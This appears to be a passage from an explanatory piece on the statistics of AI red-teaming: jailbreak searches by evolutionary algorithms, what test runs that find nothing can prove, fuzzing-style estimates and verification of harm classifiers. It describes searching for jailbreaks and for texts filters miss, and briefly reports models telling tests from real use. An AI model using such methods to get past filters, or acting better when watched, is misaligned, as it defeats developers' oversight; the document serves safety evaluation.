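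A rough calculation explains this limit. Suppose the search holds one string of n bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the better string. When i bits are wrong, each step corrects one with probability about i/(en), where e is about 2.718. When few bits are wrong, the target's movement makes another one wrong with probability about p. These two effects balance at about enp wrong bits. The chance that no bits are wrong at a given moment is then about e^(−enp). If p is c × log(n)/n, this chance equals n^(−ec), so the wait for a fully correct string is polynomial in n. If p grows faster than log(n)/n, the wait grows faster than any power of n.

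Suppose a search is trying to match a 1,000-bit target that changes once in 1,000 steps on average. The search typically has two or three bits wrong, and it matches the target exactly about 7% of the time. If the target changes once in 100 steps, the search has about 27 bits wrong, so more than 97% are still right, but an exact match occurs only about once in 600 billion steps. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) describes later work that measures how closely a search follows its target instead of how long it takes to match it exactly. For a jailbreak search, being close is useful only if a near miss scores better than other failures.

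Changes in the scoring can stop a search even if the best solution never changes. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies a problem in which each bit has a positive weight and a string's score is the total weight of its ones, so the string of all ones is always best. In one version, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and they are randomly reassigned to the bits in every generation. The search flips each bit with probability χ/n.

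If the weights stayed fixed, the average time would be polynomial for any constant χ. When the weights change, the average time is of order n log n if χ is below about 1.59 and exponential if χ is above that threshold. At χ = 3, the search gets stuck with about 73% of the bits correct.

The largest weight among the flipped bits decides the comparison. Near the optimum, the search accepts a mutation that corrects one wrong bit and spoils k − 1 correct ones if the corrected bit has the largest weight of the k, which happens with probability 1/k. When mutation flips many bits, the search accepts too many changes that spoil more bits than they correct. Gains and losses balance when χ = 2(1 − e^(−χ)), which gives the threshold of 1.59. If the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, extreme differences are rarer and the threshold rises to about 2.77.

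These results don't give a speed limit for prompt searches, because they concern bit strings and targets that can change at every step. But they show that elitism and mutation rates that work well on a fixed problem can be poor choices for a changing one. The 2020 survey notes that populations without elitism can help track a moving optimum, which is the subject of *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* (2016).

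Old results also become less useful as the changes get larger. *Expected Survival-Time Bounds for Robust Optimization Over Time under Isotropic Gaussian Dynamics* (2026) points out that if successive problems are unrelated, a search may have to start again. It also describes a different goal, finding solutions that remain acceptable through many changes. A red team could similarly record how many releases each jailbreak survives, so that the developer can see which weaknesses its repairs keep missing.

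Deployed models usually change in occasional large steps, so the theorems for fixed targets can apply between releases. Suppose a search needs at most 20,000 queries on average to find a vulnerability in any release, wherever it starts. By the argument Rudolph uses to set budgets, it succeeds within 100,000 queries with at least 80% probability. A developer can keep the target fixed by freezing one version, including its filters and settings, until the test is complete. If the developer then releases a different version, the result doesn't apply to it.

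## What a search that finds nothing can show

Suppose a tester freezes one version of a model, runs an evolutionary search for 15,000 queries and finds no jailbreak. If a particular vulnerability had a chance of at least d = 1/5,000 of turning up on every query, the search would have found it with 95% probability, so finding nothing is good evidence that it isn't there. If the chance were only d = 10^−100, the search would almost certainly have found nothing whether or not the vulnerability existed. The convergence theorems establish only that d is positive, so they can't be used to work out how many queries without a jailbreak would be good evidence of safety. Statistical methods can support a definite conclusion from a search that finds nothing, but each needs assumptions that an evolutionary search may violate.

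### Independent tests and the 3/n bound

The simplest case is a test without evolution. A tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed source, and the model fails on each with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. So 1,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

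The true rate could be anything from zero to that limit, because the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero when a test turns up no harmful answers (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). A rate at the upper limit could still mean many failures in practice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in use by multiplying the failure probability by the expected number of queries. At 0.3%, a million queries would produce 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure per million queries would take about 3 million trials with no harmful answers.

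The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose one kind of prompt always works but makes up only 0.01% of the tester's draws. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, while an attacker who knows about it can send only that kind and succeed every time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about ordinary use: without an assumption that links the test prompts to the prompts a deployed model receives, a test that finds no failures establishes no limit on failures in deployment. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no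 large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's July 2026 study asks how far a test result should change a tester's mind. It defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses within a fixed testing budget. Under one hypothesis, the model fails at an elevated rate p1. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate p0, which Kaur usually sets to half of p1. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

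[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n.

Finding no failures supports the acceptable rate more strongly than any other result of the test, so the evidence of safety cannot exceed this factor at the largest n the tester can run. Kaur reports the factor in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The formula assumes that the trials are approximately independent, that they all have the same failure rate and that the scoring rule stays fixed.

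Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts and initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, finding no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.073, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when failures are rarer, because the tester would expect few or none under either hypothesis.

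The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen change in the odds:

| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How much a clean result must lower the odds of an elevated failure rate before a developer can release a model depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds must fall by a factor of 100. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare failures developers need other kinds of evidence, rather than more prompts of the same kind.

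None of these examples tests the hypothesis that the model has no vulnerabilities. A clean result can favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but even at 0.5% a persistent attacker would soon succeed.

### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published evaluation suites. The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the failure rates, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. For five of the suites, the size implies the following:

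| Suite | Prompts | Upper limit after a clean run (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 2% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | Almost zero | 12% |

A suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of missing a 1% failure rate below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% failure rate.

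Comparing two models takes more data. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites would have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest, like EvoRefuse, tests for unnecessary refusals, and its 250 prompts are harmless. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support similar claims about safety.

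Many suites also contain groups of prompts built from the same template, and answers within a group tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has 25 prompts and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

### When each test depends on the last

In an evolutionary search, the dependence is much stronger because each prompt descends from earlier ones. Suppose half of all runs settle in a region where no prompts work, and the other half in a region where 10% of prompts work. About half of all 1,000-query runs will then find no jailbreak. For each of those empty runs, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below 0.3%, although the average rate over all runs is 5%.

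If a search finds nothing in n dependent steps, the tester can rule out with 95% confidence that every step had more than about a 3/n chance of success, whatever had happened before. This puts an upper limit on d, the lowest chance of success at any step, but the tester needs a lower limit to know when the search would have found an existing vulnerability.

Kaur's solution is to count a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start with a new random seed or operator and no information from the first. Mitra's three runs of 10,000 prompts against each Gemma model would count as three trials instead of 30,000. The exact form of the 3/n bound then applies to campaigns. If one campaign finds nothing, the success rate per campaign could still be as high as 95%. Ten campaigns that all find nothing lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

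Campaigns can provide strong evidence if they distinguish well between safe and unsafe models. Let q1 be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a model with the elevated risk, and q0 the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A clean campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). Kaur gives invented values to show the range:

| q1 | q0 | Odds of elevated risk after one clean campaign | After five |
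|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divided by 9 | Divided by 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | Divided by 1.5 | Divided by 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An attack's success rate is therefore not enough to interpret its failures. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, finding nothing is no evidence that the tested model is safe.

To estimate q1, the tester can run the same search on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. If an evolutionary search finds a known flaw in nine of ten runs, the tester has evidence that it can find similar flaws within the same budget, which a convergence theorem doesn't provide. But an unknown flaw may be harder to find than the known one, and a model that detects the test may behave better than it would in use. Kaur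 considers the power of adaptive testing to detect rare failures the theory's most important open question.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Software testers have a different way to judge whether to continue a search. Fuzzing automatically tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares it to ecology, with inputs as animals and kinds of program behaviour as species. A biologist who keeps catching species they haven't caught before has reason to think that many others remain unseen.

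The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number:

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. It works because, if you remove one test at random, the others lack its kind only when that kind appeared once. The share of tests whose kind appeared once therefore estimates how often a further test would show something new.

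If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 10,000 independent tests, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The tester can expect another new kind after about 830 more tests. The 0.12% could come from one unseen kind or from 1,200 unseen kinds with a one-in-a-million chance each. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds from the numbers seen once and seen twice. If six kinds were seen twice, the estimate is 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds.

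When a search finds no failures, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind is zero. Böhme therefore counts harmless behaviour too. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library, and each path through the program's code counted as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes. A first crash would also count as a new kind, so the chance that the next input would cause one couldn't exceed the chance that it would reveal a new kind.

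The number of unseen paths was harder to estimate. After 24 hours, the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

A red team could count kinds of answers in the same way, but no program sorts a language model's answers into kinds the way a fuzzer sorts inputs by code path. If every differently worded answer counts as its own kind, nearly every test finds a new kind and the estimate stays close to 100%. With only ten broad kinds, the estimate soon reaches zero, even if many ways to produce each kind remain unknown. Böhme also stresses that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate, so a red team's estimate would leave out any prompt its rewriting model can't produce.

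### What adaptive search does to the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate can fail badly when tests aren't independent, as it assumes they are. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, illustrate this with a "sticky" Markov chain. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds, and at each step the chain has a 99% chance of repeating the last kind and a 1% chance of drawing one at random. After 10,000 steps, it has shown only about 100 kinds. Most of them appeared many times in a row and only about one appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new kind is about 0.01%, but a fresh random draw would show one 99.99% of the time.

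An evolutionary search can behave similarly when it fills its population with close variants of one prompt. Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out a window of neighbouring steps along with each test. The window must be long enough that the chain's later position barely depends on its earlier one. On the 20-bit trap function, an elitist search can stay in one place for about 10^26 steps, so no practical window would be long enough.

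An adaptive search's chance of success also changes as it runs. In the word puzzle, a search whose current word is TREAT has about a 1 in 32,000 chance per step of producing BREAD. If it first finds BREAT, the chance rises to 1 in 305. A tester who scored only complete successes would record only failures before and after that step, even though the chance of success had risen a hundredfold.

Fuzzers that build on their most promising inputs have the same problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially understate the remaining risk when used with these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

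Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested estimators on eight programs. With independent inputs, the Good–Turing estimate was usually too high, because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once and the formula counts each separately. An overestimate wastes testing time but doesn't create false confidence. With adaptive fuzzing, a version that used only the inputs since the fuzzer's last discovery was too low for every program, typically by a factor of about 2,600. Two estimators that track each starting input separately were too high, typically by factors of about 70 and 33. Adaptive search therefore makes the estimate unreliable, and whether it is too high or too low depends on how it is corrected.

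Another approach compares the results of separate campaigns. If one finds 40 kinds of failure, another finds 30 and 20 appear in both, the capture-recapture method estimates a total of 40 × 30/20 = 60, of which 10 remain unseen. This assumes that a failure found by one campaign is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) calls dependence between lists the method's known weakness, and notes that the estimate is also too low when some items are easier to find than others. Two runs of the same evolutionary search are likely to find the same easy failures, so their overlap could make an incomplete list look nearly complete.

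### Verifying a filter instead of testing it

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested. For prompts, that set is hard to define because there is no precise rule for which strings of tokens are harmful. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Beyond Red-Teaming* by working inside the classifier that acts as a filter.

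A classifier of this type first turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its activations. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues define a harmful region as a box around the activations of known harmful texts. Because the final layer is simple, a single calculation finds the lowest score anywhere in the box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier provably flags every text whose activations lie in the box.

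Suppose a filter uses only two activations, x and y, and flags a text when 2x − y is above zero. If known harmful texts have x between 1 and 3 and y between 0 and 1, the lowest value in the box is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the proof succeeds. Adding a harmful text at x = 0, y = −1 enlarges the box. The filter flags this text too, since 2x − y is again 1, but the larger box has a corner at x = 0, y = 1, where the value is −1. The proof therefore fails, even though no known harmful text lies near that corner.

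The researchers trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built box-shaped regions from 10,000 toxic texts. Every box they tried contained points that the classifier would miss, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so the failures weren't only due to empty corners.

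They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same activations, and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. They used a threshold that balances missed toxic texts against false alarms, and a cautious one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a separate test set. That set also contained 100 harmless texts:

| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Coverage, cautious threshold | Harmless texts flagged |
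|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 6 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |

BERT's 100% applies to the fitted distribution. Some of the real toxic texts used to fit it still scored below the cautious threshold. An attacker can also search for texts the filter misses rather than drawing them at random from the distribution.

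A successful proof for a box would cover only texts whose activations fall inside it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single large box contained just 23% of the toxic texts that weren't used to build it. The proof covers only the final layer, so it can't establish where the rest of the network will place a new prompt. Kezins and colleagues also can't turn a missed point back into text, and their regions cover toxicity but not other harms, such as help with weapons. The method can reveal weaknesses without searching for prompts, but it doesn't provide a complete list of them.

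### A clean result and a found failure

Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing doesn't show that the risk is low. They cite evidence that bugs often escape detection, especially when red teams have limited access or resources. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous behaviour even from a well-funded team.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify claiming that a system is safe, acknowledges that red teams will miss some threats. It says developers should also show a margin of safety, for example by testing whether a model can do easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model fails even at those, an undiscovered jailbreak for that task matters less because the model couldn't give much help with it.

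Red-teaming is still worth doing because a found failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If a tester reproduces a jailbreak and the judge was right about it, the model can fail in that way, however unrepresentative the search was. Kaur notes that if a procedure would wrongly report such a failure 1% of the time and always reports a real one, a report multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by 100. For a very rare failure, a clean result barely changes those odds.

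Finding no failures is sometimes stronger evidence about how often a model fails than finding one. If 520 prompts are used to test whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, even one failure favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at 1%. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, and the lower rate is still half of it, one failure is stronger evidence than none.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from leading AI systems. Each reproduced case gives the developer a specific failure to repair, as Liang and colleagues did, and a prompt to retest afterwards.
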